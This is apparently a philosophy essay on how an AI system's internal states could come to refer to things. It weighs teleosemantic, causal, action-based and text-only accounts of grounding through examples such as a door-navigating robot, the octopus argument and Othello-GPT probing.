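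Shea's book gives a reason to think that representations could not explain success and failure without a selection history. Two machines might form by chance, Catcher, which reliably catches passing objects, and Misser, which reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If a random change then made Catcher miss as well, we could say that it now misjudges where objects are going, or equally that it now correctly does what Misser does, because nothing about Catcher made catching a success and missing a failure. If catching had earlier helped Catcher to learn, missing would count as a failure. True representations explain success and false ones explain failure, so they have nothing to explain without a standard for telling success from failure.

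This is persuasive for simple machines, and it requires little, because the history can be very short. Swampman would start to acquire functions as soon as he learned from feedback. Shea also applies the argument only to simple unconscious states, and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start. That is a large concession, since the conscious thoughts are what made the objection convincing.

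Other philosophers define function without reference to history. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait's function is whatever it could do that would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions as soon as he exists. Shea objects that this gives each trait too many functions, because a great many effects would be useful in some circumstance.

### Demski's version

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski defends a version of teleosemantics that relies less on biology. On this version, a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. A map and a city carry the same amount of information about each other, so mutual information can't explain why only the map is about something. Demski's version can, because the mapmaker altered the map to fit the city and not the reverse.

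Demski argues that a sentence gets its meaning from a whole society's work to keep words matched to things, by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. On this view, lies are not counterexamples, because "the sun is green today" has the same meaning even when the speaker isn't trying to match the words to the sun.

Demski's answer to Swampman depends on what "optimised" means. A thing is historically optimised if some process shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing it serves a purpose, whatever its origin. Structural optimisation gives Swampman's thoughts meaning immediately, because we can predict them well by supposing they fit the world. The drawback is that drifting gas has probably spelled out "1+1=2" by chance somewhere in the universe, and this would be meaningful too.

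Historical optimisation excludes the gas, but also Swampman's first thoughts. His thoughts would soon acquire meaning because his brain would begin adjusting them to fit the swamp, whereas the pattern in the gas falls apart at once. Demski regards this as a choice between two workable definitions and does not insist on either. A commenter proposed a third, on which a state needs one mechanism that produces it and another that uses it, whether or not anything selected them. Swampman has both mechanisms, while the gas has neither. But the commenter conceded that, without a history, there may be several mechanisms the state could be for.

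Demski's definition doesn't solve the distality problem by itself. Training fits the robot's state more closely to doors by changing how the state responds to images, so we still have to ask whether training fitted the state to reflect doors or images.

### What training selects in the robot

Shea describes a simple robot that moves along a line to a location set by an internal register. The register changes at random until the robot happens to stop at a power source, and recharging then fixes the setting. From then on the robot returns to the power source from any starting point, and reaching it has become a task function through learning. Our delivery robot could acquire functions in a similar way if it received a reward each time it got through a doorway, and training strengthened whatever had led to the reward. The accounts then give these results for the frog and the robot:

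| Account | Frog's state | Snapping at a pellet | Robot's state | Closed glass door at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Error | Way through | Error |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | Correct | Clear view through a doorway | Correct |
| Shea | Something flyish | Error | Open door or way through | Error |

Millikan's and Shea's accounts rule out several of the contents that were a problem for causal theories. Driving into a pane of glass never got the robot through a doorway, so the state doesn't mean "open door or closed glass door". It doesn't matter that the lobby door would have fooled the robot during training, because only the robot's actual successes count. The state also doesn't mean "open door in daylight", because daylight helped the robot see the gap but didn't help it fit through. A resident's question and a technician's laptop can both switch on the state,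 but neither explains why training kept it. The camera image is ruled out for the same reason as the image on the frog's retina.

Neander's account also excludes the image, but it does not count the collision in the lobby as an error. A robot with only a camera can't detect clean glass at night, so training can't have selected its state for responding to the absence of glass. That verdict is hard to accept for a state the robot uses to determine where it can drive. With an ultrasonic sensor, the robot could detect glass, and the same collision could then be an error.

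None of the accounts clearly implies that the state means "open door", as the engineer labelled it. If the robot trained only on doors, every gap it drove through was an open door, but it got through because of the gap. Shea discusses a similar case, a frog that finds pools to spawn in by recognising pitcher plants. The frog's state represents water rather than pitcher plants, because spawning succeeds wherever there is suitable water. By that reasoning, the robot's state means "way through" and would be equally true of an archway with no door. "Open door" becomes a better candidate if the robot has a separate state for archways, because Shea holds that states with different effects on behaviour usually differ in content.

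The robot's reward raises another difficulty. Food nourishes a frog whether or not anything records the meal, but getting through a doorway strengthens the robot's state only if some device, such as a position sensor, registers the crossing and triggers the reward. Selection therefore favoured the content "the sensor will register a crossing" at least as directly as "way through", and when the sensor fails, one can be true while the other is false. Animals learn from internal reward signals too, and Shea accepts that a rat acquires a new task function when it learns to press a lever for direct brain stimulation. But evolution has tied such signals to food and safety in most animals, whereas only the engineers' choice of sensor ties the robot's reward to doorways. This leaves room for the objection that the engineers supplied the meaning.

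## What acting on the environment adds to observing it

Learning by trial and error requires the robot to act, but so far its actions have mattered mainly because they earned rewards. Acting also gives the robot evidence that it could not get by watching. Suppose that a switch on a corridor door turns on the light behind it whenever the door opens. The robot has passed this door 1,000 times. On 400 occasions the door was open and the corridor lit, and on the other 600 the door was closed and the corridor dark. The "door open" state came on in 380 of the first group and 12 of the second. So

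Pr(state on | door open) = Pr(state on | corridor lit) = 380/400 = 0.95.

With the door closed and the corridor dark, the figure is 12/600, or 0.02. The state is an equally good sign of an open door and of a lit corridor. More passes like these, however many, would not separate the two, because none would include an open door with a dark corridor or a closed door with a lit one.

An intervention sets a variable's value rather than observing it. Suppose the robot turns the light off by radio 100 times while the door is open. The state should still come on about 95 times if it responds to the door, but only about twice if it responds to the light.

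Interventions can also show which of two things causes the other. In the robot's records, the door is open whenever the light is on, so Pr(door open | light on) = 1. But if the robot turns on the light itself, the door is no more likely to be open than usual, so Pr(door open | do(light on)) = 0.4. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the joint probabilities of two variables are in general compatible with either one causing the other. Observation can't settle which is the cause without further assumptions.

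Watching would sometimes be enough, for example if the bulb failed and the robot saw an open door with a dark corridor. But the robot would have to wait for such an event, and it might mistake the cause, since a power cut could both darken the corridor and lock the door. A robot that turns the light on and off at random times avoids both problems.

The experiment can change the state as well as reveal what it responds to. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, the state may already mean "way through", because the light never helped the robot through a doorway. If the state responds only to the light, it is then a poor guide to whether there is a way through. But if training continues while the light goes on and off at random, the robot will get through dark open doorways and fail at lit closed ones, so training will favour a state that responds to the door. This requires someone to work the switch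 and the robot to learn from the results, but an engineer could work the switch instead of the robot.

An agent can use action to separate two things only if it can vary one without the other. The robot can't open a door without making a gap in the wall, so nothing it does to doors will separate "open door" from "way through". It can separate an open door from the camera image of one, because covering the lens removes the image while the door stays open. But it learns the result of every experiment through its sensors. It can check the door without the camera by using another sensor, such as touch, but it can't check the door without using any sensor at all. Action therefore narrows the distality problem but doesn't remove it.

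### What competence requires

Two theorems link competence to an internal model of the environment. In the first, Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision from partial information, such as a doctor judging a patient's risk. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. The doctor might move, for example, to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The theorem assumes that the agent still decides almost as well as possible after any local intervention, which alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and after any random mixture of such interventions.

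Such an agent's decisions alone would be enough for us to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. We would gradually change the mixture of interventions and note the points where the agent's decision changed. We could then work out from those points which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the decisions are optimal, the model is exact except in a few finely tuned environments. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

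A robot that judges doors correctly even after someone tampers with the lights must therefore have information that its 1,000 passes did not contain. It could have gained this information by intervening, from an engineer's experiments, or from built-in assumptions, and the theorem doesn't identify which. The theorem applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

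The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that do change their environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent accepts goals made up of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Researchers use "world model" for many things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but here it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

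Suppose a stiff door opens on a given push with probability p = 0.9. We let the robot choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose the likelier goal. It will choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, changing over at about k = 90. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of p, although we have looked only at the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate p̂ obtained in this way satisfies

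|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 when n = 11 and about 0.045 when n = 101. An agent that can achieve longer goals must have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a model at all. They tested the method in simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

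### What the theorems leave open about reference

Richens and colleagues say their result shows only that the policy encodes a model. They make no claim about how the agent uses the model or what it knows, so the result does not establish that a capable robot has states that refer to doors. The model they recover is also in the researcher's vocabulary. We found p by giving the robot goals about a door opening, and we assumed that those goals were about the door.

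Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of the environment, even if every state looks the same to them. The theorem still applies because the goals concern the real states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If we state the goals in terms of observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Whether competence requires a model of doors or only of camera images therefore depends on which we choose to score the robot on.

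In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for agents that do well only on average. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, then their memories match except for the labels. A state labelled "door open" in one robot could be labelled G17 in another. Nayebi also stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A robot that never has to tell a doorway from an archway need not have separate states for them.

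The theorems still support part of the sufficiency claim. They show that an agent couldn't succeed at a wide range of goals through luck or a few simple reflexes, so training for such success will tend to produce states that carry information about the environment. But something else, such as the state's selection history, has to determine whether a state represents the door or the image.

### Symbols for the agent's own actions

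An engineer could object that selection history is where people supply the meaning without acknowledging it. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned this worry into a general test, the zero semantical commitment condition. To pass, an agent must start without any meanings, and nobody who already understands meanings may add them later. The agent may have sensors, motors, programs and ways of learning, as long as none of these already involves meaning.

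Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals for grounding symbols and concluded that all of them failed. For example, if the neural network in Harnad's proposal learns from examples that a teacher has chosen and corrected, its categories come from the teacher. A network without a teacher still has biases that a designer built in, and somebody has to check whether its groupings make sense.

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi propose their own solution, action-based semantics, which begins with movement. They describe a laboratory robot made of two connected machines. When the robot turns left by 32 degrees, the first machine enters a certain internal state. The second machine reads this state in less detail and registers only a left turn. It takes an unused symbol from its stock, stores it with the state, and uses the same symbol whenever a similar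 state occurs. At this stage, the symbol's meaning is the internal state that the action produced. The action's purpose plays no part in that meaning, which is supposed to keep the designer's purposes out of it.

The drawback is that the symbols are about very little. A symbol paired with the state that follows a push on the door may name that state, or perhaps the push, but nothing makes it refer to the door. It also seems unable to be wrong, because if the robot performs an action badly or at random, the symbol names whatever action occurred. Taddeo and Floridi concede that their semantics is minimal and does not cover truth, but we wanted to explain how a symbol refers to the door.

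The proposal also seems unlikely to meet Taddeo and Floridi's own condition. The second machine must learn to use its symbols consistently, and they suggest that it does so by strengthening the pairings it uses most. To explain why agents would learn this way, they imagine a simulated evolution in which some regions of the environment give extra energy to agents that do. They argue that the environment, not a programmer, then does the selecting. But a programmer decides how much energy each region of a simulation provides. Their solution fails if that counts as supplying meaning. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the built-in biases of a network that learns without a teacher should count against Harnad.

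### Predictions and shared words

In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) argues that a robot's belief that a particular cup is on the table is grounded only if the cup caused the belief and the belief supports predictions about what will happen to the cup if the robot acts in various ways. Roy represents such beliefs as schemas, which are networks linking sensor readings, categories and actions. Every basic action ends in success or failure, and the robot records the result as a further sign of the state of its environment. Roy's robot Ripley, which has cameras in its gripper, keeps track of the objects on a table while it looks away, and corrects its model if someone moves them.

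Roy adds prediction because a purely sensory theory seems to need an inner viewer to interpret sensory pictures. A belief needs no such viewer if it guides action and the robot can check it. In the lobby, the robot would predict from "door open" that it can drive forward without hitting anything. When it hits the glass, the prediction fails, so the robot can discover the error for itself. The theories in the last two sections required only that an outside observer be able to tell that the state was false.

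The definition doesn't fully explain reference, because it requires predictions "regarding that cup" without specifying what makes them about the cup. One could reasonably reply that the cup connects the predictions about sight, touch and movement, since no single image plays a part in them all. But the robot checks every prediction against its sensations, so a belief about the whole pattern of expected sensations would pass the same checks as a belief about the cup.

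The AI researcher Luc Steels had robots develop words together. In the guessing game that Taddeo and Floridi describe, one agent names an object in a scene that both can perceive, and the other tries to find it by trial and error. Over many games they can settle on a shared vocabulary. According to van Hateren's *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015), Steels's 2008 chapter *The symbol grounding problem has been solved. So what's next?* showed that robots communicating about coloured samples can arrive at stable meanings for their symbols.

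A second robot helps with the distality problem. Two robots standing in different places receive different images of the same door, so a word that tracked only the speaker's image would be of little use to the listener. The robots communicate better with words for things that both can detect. A second robot helps less with the disjunction problem, because two robots with the same kind of camera could both call a closed glass door "open" and still understand each other.

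Whether the game solves Harnad's problem depends on what each robot already has before it plays. Taddeo and Floridi hold that an agent's symbols must have meaning before communication starts, and that the game only gets agents to share them. Van Hateren also treats Steels's result as progress on how agents align their symbols, and thinks the harder question is how a symbol comes to be about anything at all. So Steels's title overstates the result, although the experiments show that robots can develop a working vocabulary without anyone giving them a dictionary.

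### Rewards that people choose

Steels still designed the game and decided what counted as winning, and Roy designed much of the structure of the schemas by hand. Roy doesn't see this as a problem because, under his definition, grounding depends on how the robot acquires, checks and maintains its beliefs, regardless of who designed the elements of those beliefs.

If the condition forbids all built-in structure, it is too strict. Evolution gave the frog its prey detector, but nobody concludes that the frog's states have only derived meaning. Taddeo and Floridi themselves allow evolution to determine how their robot's second machine reads the first. The objection must therefore be that engineers, unlike evolution, already have meanings of their own to pass on.

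Van Hateren applies this complaint to goals. He holds that a causal connection alone doesn't make a symbol about anything, and that aboutness arose because organisms contain an estimate of their own reproductive prospects. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour more, which may lead it to something better. Lineages with bad estimates tend to die out, so the estimate is about real fitness, and the factors in it are about the things that affect fitness. If engineers instead breed robots for speed, the robots' symbols "remain parasitic on human goals and symbols". The natural remedy would be robots that reproduce for their own ends, but van Hateren thinks there are compelling reasons not to build them.

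But the engineers who choose our robot's reward don't also choose what its internal states mean. The reward strengthens the same connections whatever anyone thinks it is for. On the selection accounts, a reward for crossing any gap produces a state that means "way through", even if the engineers wanted "open door" and gave it that label. Their label is then wrong, which it couldn't be if they had supplied the meaning. Similarly, farmers bred sheepdogs for a human purpose, but a sheepdog's perception of sheep doesn't get its content from the farmer.

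The objection is stronger when the reward is a person's judgement. If a resident presses a button whenever the robot seems to have done well, training favours whatever pleases the resident, and the resulting states may be about approval as much as about doors. A teacher's labels similarly pass on the teacher's categories, including any mistakes. The most defensible version of the condition would let people set up the learning process, but would not let us explain what the symbols mean by appealing to what those people meant. A reward for crossing doorways can meet that version.

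### Whether the agent needs a body

All these examples involve robots, but software agents also act and receive feedback. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that this can be enough for grounding. They use "embodiment" to mean spatial presence in the physical world, and "grounding" to mean consistent, causal links between symbols and things outside the symbols. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and argue that all of these except prediction require grounding, but none requires a body. An agent can learn about causes in any environment with consistent rules where it can observe the effects of its actions.

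Their main example is a language-model agent on a server. It can edit files, write its own tools and use the internet, and a cooperative person carries out its instructions when, for instance, a website blocks bots. If asked to make money, the agent might sell software, compare the returns from its products, and expand the ones that do best.

Roy's earlier framework requires that an agent's basic cycle of sensing and acting not pass through another agent. If somebody tells a robot that there is a cup on the table, the robot's belief is not directly grounded. By this standard, the online agent has no direct grounding for anything it knows only through its human helper, but it can delete a file and check that the file is gone without help. Roy deliberately excludes agents in purely virtual worlds because the framework is meant to be a theory of physical meaning. It therefore leaves open whether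 such an agent could have grounded symbols for files.

I see no good reason to deny that interacting with files and web pages could ground an agent's symbols for them, since they affect the agent and the agent affects them. Symbols for physical things are a harder case.

 

Suppose a software agent manages a building's doors through their electronic locks. It can send a command to open the door of flat 12 and then read a status field that shows "open". This agent has two-way causal contact with a physical door, although it has no body in the building. Ma and Narayanan answer the objection that computers are themselves physical by pointing out that the same computation can run on any hardware. But this doesn't settle what the symbols refer to, because the same program connected to another building would be managing different doors.

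The software agent lacks a second way to check whether the door is open. If the status field sticks at "open", the agent can't look at the door or push it, so it has no way to distinguish "the door is open" from "the field reads 'open'". A robot in the corridor could drive up to the door and check, but an engineer could give the software agent the same advantage by connecting it to a camera and a motor on the door. A body is therefore useful because it usually provides several independent ways to sense and change the same thing. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build.

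## Whether a model trained on text alone needs its own contact with the world

The software agent that works the building's locks at least receives a signal when a door opens. Suppose the residents also have a chatbot trained only on text. Someone asks why their front door sticks in wet weather, and the chatbot correctly answers that damp air makes wood swell. A certain pattern of activations occurs inside the chatbot whenever a conversation turns to doors, although it has never sensed or moved one. The necessity claim, which makes reference depend on a system's own contact with the world, implies that this pattern does not refer to doors.

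### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text is not enough for natural language understanding (NLU). The leading language models at the time were systems such as BERT and GPT-2. Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. It learns to predict how B will reply to A, and one day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

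The octopus manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A finds this meaningful, but only because A interprets it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no useful answer.

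The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey.
2. A model whose only training task is to predict strings receives only form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out how expressions pair up with anything outside language.
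4. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller support the third step by imagining a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asked to run a program. The request seems unfair, and they think this shows what is missing from the training data. They acknowledge that real code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input, but reply that a model could use these only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. This reply is weak because a unit test is more text, and a model that has to predict the second half of one will do better if it works out what the program does.

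Bender and Koller meant the bear example to show what no amount of text could teach. When they described the emergency to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't strictly refute the argument, because developers now train chatbots on more than string prediction, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data goes beyond form. But it makes the third step harder to believe, since people also get most of their knowledge about surviving bears from reading.

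Even if Bender and Koller's argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that a model needs its own contact with the world. They ask whether a model can learn to recover what speakers intend, and they point out that the octopus couldn't recognize a coconut if shown one. But most people couldn't recognize enriched uranium, and they can still refer to it.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) draw on the externalist tradition in the philosophy of language, which holds that a word refers to something because of the word's history, whatever the speaker has experienced or believes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes their position as the view that a model's inputs are not bare strings, because people have been using those words to refer to things. This challenges the second step of the octopus argument. Someone who reads about the mathematician Peano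 in a book can then refer to him, and a model that learns the name from the same book may be able to do so too.

The externalist view is plausible for the words a model produces but explains less about the model's internal states. A photocopy of the book also contains the name "Peano", which still refers to him, but nothing inside the photocopier does. Rhee accepts that language transmits reference but makes the related complaint that the chain doesn't explain how inherited reference guides a model's behaviour.

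*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects the externalist view even for words. It argues that only the speaker's intentions can settle an expression's meaning, because the same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. Rhee observes that a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Whether that ability involves anything like an intention depends on whether the internal states that produce it have content, so we need an account of those states.

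### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière give such an account in the February 2026 version of their paper. They apply teleosemantics and set two conditions. A state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Text can satisfy the informational condition because people write about things they have seen and used. Even the form of language reflects the world to some extent. For example, the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. The chatbot is connected to doors through other people, which is also how most people are connected to enriched uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model is substantially different from a person or an animal because it depends completely on such indirect connections.

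This dependence on people differs from derived meaning, which a state has only because someone interprets it. A student's thoughts about uranium may owe their content to a teacher, but they remain about uranium when nobody is interpreting them. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a language model's states likewise became connected to uranium through people, but don't need a person to interpret them to have that content.

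The selection condition is harder to meet. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its success depends only on the text. Developers then fine-tune the model, often by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simple case in which the judges care only about factual accuracy. One answer might be that damp air makes wooden doors swell, and the other that it makes them shrink. The judges choose the first, and a training method called direct preference optimisation makes the model more likely to give answers like the first and less likely to give answers like the second.

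On their account, this training preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states help by carrying information about things such as doors. The states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information, even if they sometimes fail to do so.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since most of its impressive abilities come from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from having impressive abilities, because simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive output without any. This reply is fair, but it commits them to a strange result. Suppose that pre-training alone happened to give a second model exactly the same parameters as the fine-tuned one. The two models would give the same answers about doors,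 but any states that owed their content to fine-tuning in the first model would lack that content in the second. Anyone who accepts the usual teleosemantic verdict that Swampman's states lack content should accept this too.

A more serious difficulty is that fine-tuning strengthens whatever the judges prefer, including confident falsehoods. So we could say that training selected the chatbot's states for carrying information about what judges will approve, just as a reward from a position sensor may select a robot's states for predicting the sensor. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about determining exact contents as misguided, but here the two candidate contents, the state of the doors and the judges' approval, lead to different predictions whenever the judges are wrong. Which candidate is right plausibly depends on how the judges work. The state of the doors explains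 which answers they prefer if they measure doors or consult good records, but it may not if they go by what sounds right.

Fine-tuning is also a less clear counterexample to the necessity claim than it first seems. If people judge the model's own answers, those answers affect the judges and the judgements then change the model, so the model has two-way causal contact with the world through people. A cleaner counterexample would be a model that learned from judgements of another model's answers. Doors would then affect the judges and, through them, the model, without the model having done anything. If this kind of selection is enough for reference, a system doesn't need to have acted on the world itself.

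### What a model learned from lists of Othello moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. People can describe a single state of affairs in an enormous number of ways, and a model needs far fewer parameters to represent the state of affairs and work out the likely wording than to memorise the descriptions. Training for prediction should therefore favour internal states that track the facts behind the text, at least in some domains.

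Their main evidence comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The model, Othello-GPT, was given neither the board nor the rules. It was trained on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which players can move. The moves were legal but otherwise random, and the model's only task was to predict the next one.

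The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then looked for the state of the board in the model's activations using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The best probe misidentified the contents of a square only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random parameters, so most of the information must have come from training the model, not the probe.

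A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for instance one with a white disc turned black. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because later layers partly reversed it using information from earlier in the game. If the model used its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

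They tried this on 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. For each position, they took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed:

| Positions | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
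| Impossible in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The model's predictions followed the altered board almost perfectly, even for positions that no legal game could have produced. The experiment also gives an example of error, since the model's altered record of the board is wrong about the game it was given. This explains why the model predicts moves that are illegal in that game.

Li and colleagues' linear probes, which read the board from weighted sums of activations, were all wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network does encode the board linearly, but as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. This code suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because it labels each disc relative to the player about to move. Changing a disc's code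 from "yours" to "mine" altered the network's predictions in the expected way. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

These results are good evidence that prediction can produce internal states that track something not explicit in the training data. They are weaker evidence that the states refer to anything beyond the text. The 20 million random games had no physical boards, and a program could calculate each position from the list of moves and the rules alone. Whether the door of flat 12 is open doesn't follow from any text in this way. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 championship games between human players, and the best probe there had an error rate of 9.4%. Those moves depended on what people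 saw on a board, but the position still followed from the moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise that games have unusually clear rules, and claim only that something similar may happen in other limited domains.

### Images and bodies

If training on text can satisfy both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, reference doesn't require images or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body aren't sufficient for reference, because a model could have both without the right history of selection.

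Coelho Mollo and Millière's example for images is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP links the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, but its training rewarded only correct matching, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking dogs. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction. If representing the board is an efficient way to predict Othello moves, representing dogs should be an efficient way to match dog photographs with captions about dogs. Either both kinds of training can select states for tracking the things the data depend on, or Othello-GPT's states may also lack the function of tracking the board.

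Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a language model with a body is SayCan, a system that combines a language model with a robot. If our delivery robot worked like this, the language model would turn "take this to flat 12" into a series of steps, and separate software would carry them out. A collision with the lobby door would leave the language model unchanged, so its state for "door" would have the same history as before. They conclude that the body adds nothing to what the state refers to. But newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and movements together. This training can select states because they help the robot succeed, which gives those states a further connection to physical things.

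A body may still help a model refer to particular things. Text could connect a model to doors in general, but it is hard to see how the model could refer to a newly installed door before someone mentions it. A robot could do so after seeing the door.

### Harnad's thousand words

In the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad replied to the abstract of the 2023 preprint, having only skimmed the rest. He agrees that people learn most words through other words. According to research he cites from 2016, someone who already had about 1,000 grounded words could learn every other word in a dictionary from definitions alone. But those first words must be grounded directly, because otherwise definitions lead only to more definitions. By direct grounding, Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things the words refer to. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they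 have plenty of direct experience of other things. A text-only model has no direct experience, so Harnad thinks its words have meaning only for us.

The causal chain that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe runs from the model's state for "apple" through text to people who have picked up apples. Because the chain leads outside language, the worry about circular definitions doesn't apply to it. Harnad also requires the system to have direct experience of its own, because a description of an apple is no use to someone who doesn't already understand enough of the words in it. That seems right about understanding. But a person blind from birth can refer to red without being able to recognise it, and Harnad allows different people to have different sets of directly grounded words. It is hard to see how that person's experience of apples helps the word "red" refer to red, except by helping them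 understand what others say about red.

Harnad contradicts Coelho Mollo and Millière only if reference requires understanding, which they deny. If "grounding" means the ability to recognise and handle things, they can agree with him that a text-only model doesn't have it. Harnad thinks a robot that could recognise and handle things as well as a person, throughout a lifetime, might mean what it said.

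### Whether the model's connection to the world is its own

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways in which a person with a question, h, can arrive at claims about the world. The person can read and interpret what other people have written, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. The model is reliable for that question if

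P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

On this view, every claim a person gets from the model is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable human writing. Any other claim counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. People can also learn about the world by direct experience, but a model trained on text alone has no equivalent.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept all of this. In the formal framework, a user always interprets the output, so the output has only derived meaning by assumption. The framework doesn't test whether the model's internal states have content of their own. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models don't solve the problem because they lack unmediated access to the world, but the dispute is over whether reference requires such access.

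In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) treat grounding as a matter of degree, which we should assess separately for each task. If someone asks a robot for the red mug to the left of the bowl, we can check whether it identifies the correct mug, whether it still does so in poor light, and whether it can also find a red mug behind the bowl. We should also ask whether success at such tasks shaped its internal states. Quigley and Maynard conclude that language models do fairly well on linguistic tasks but, without grounded interaction, have not been selected for success at tasks in the world.

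The two sides directly disagree if giving accurate answers about doors counts as a task in the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold. If only tasks like opening doors count, both sides could be right. The chatbot's training may have selected its states for giving true answers about doors, but it didn't select them for getting through doors. On Quigley and Maynard's approach, the chatbot's grounding could be good for the first task and poor for the second. It would be odd to conclude that "door" refers to doors only when the chatbot is answering questions, so their measure seems to be about more than reference.

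Cojocariu challenges both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas developers select language models for producing adequate language. On this view, the model's selection history is connected to the world through the people who rate its answers, and its causal link to things like doors is inherited and less direct than an animal's contact with its surroundings.

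The point about raters is strong when they judge only how an answer sounds, but weaker when they check the facts, because a well-written answer can then still fail. Also, if a model borrows its connection to the world from raters, that doesn't show the connection is missing. A child who learns about uranium from a teacher's corrections borrows the connection too, although the child also has a lot of direct experience. Teleosemantics itself doesn't clearly require close contact with the world, so Cojocariu needs a further argument that a borrowed connection is too weak.

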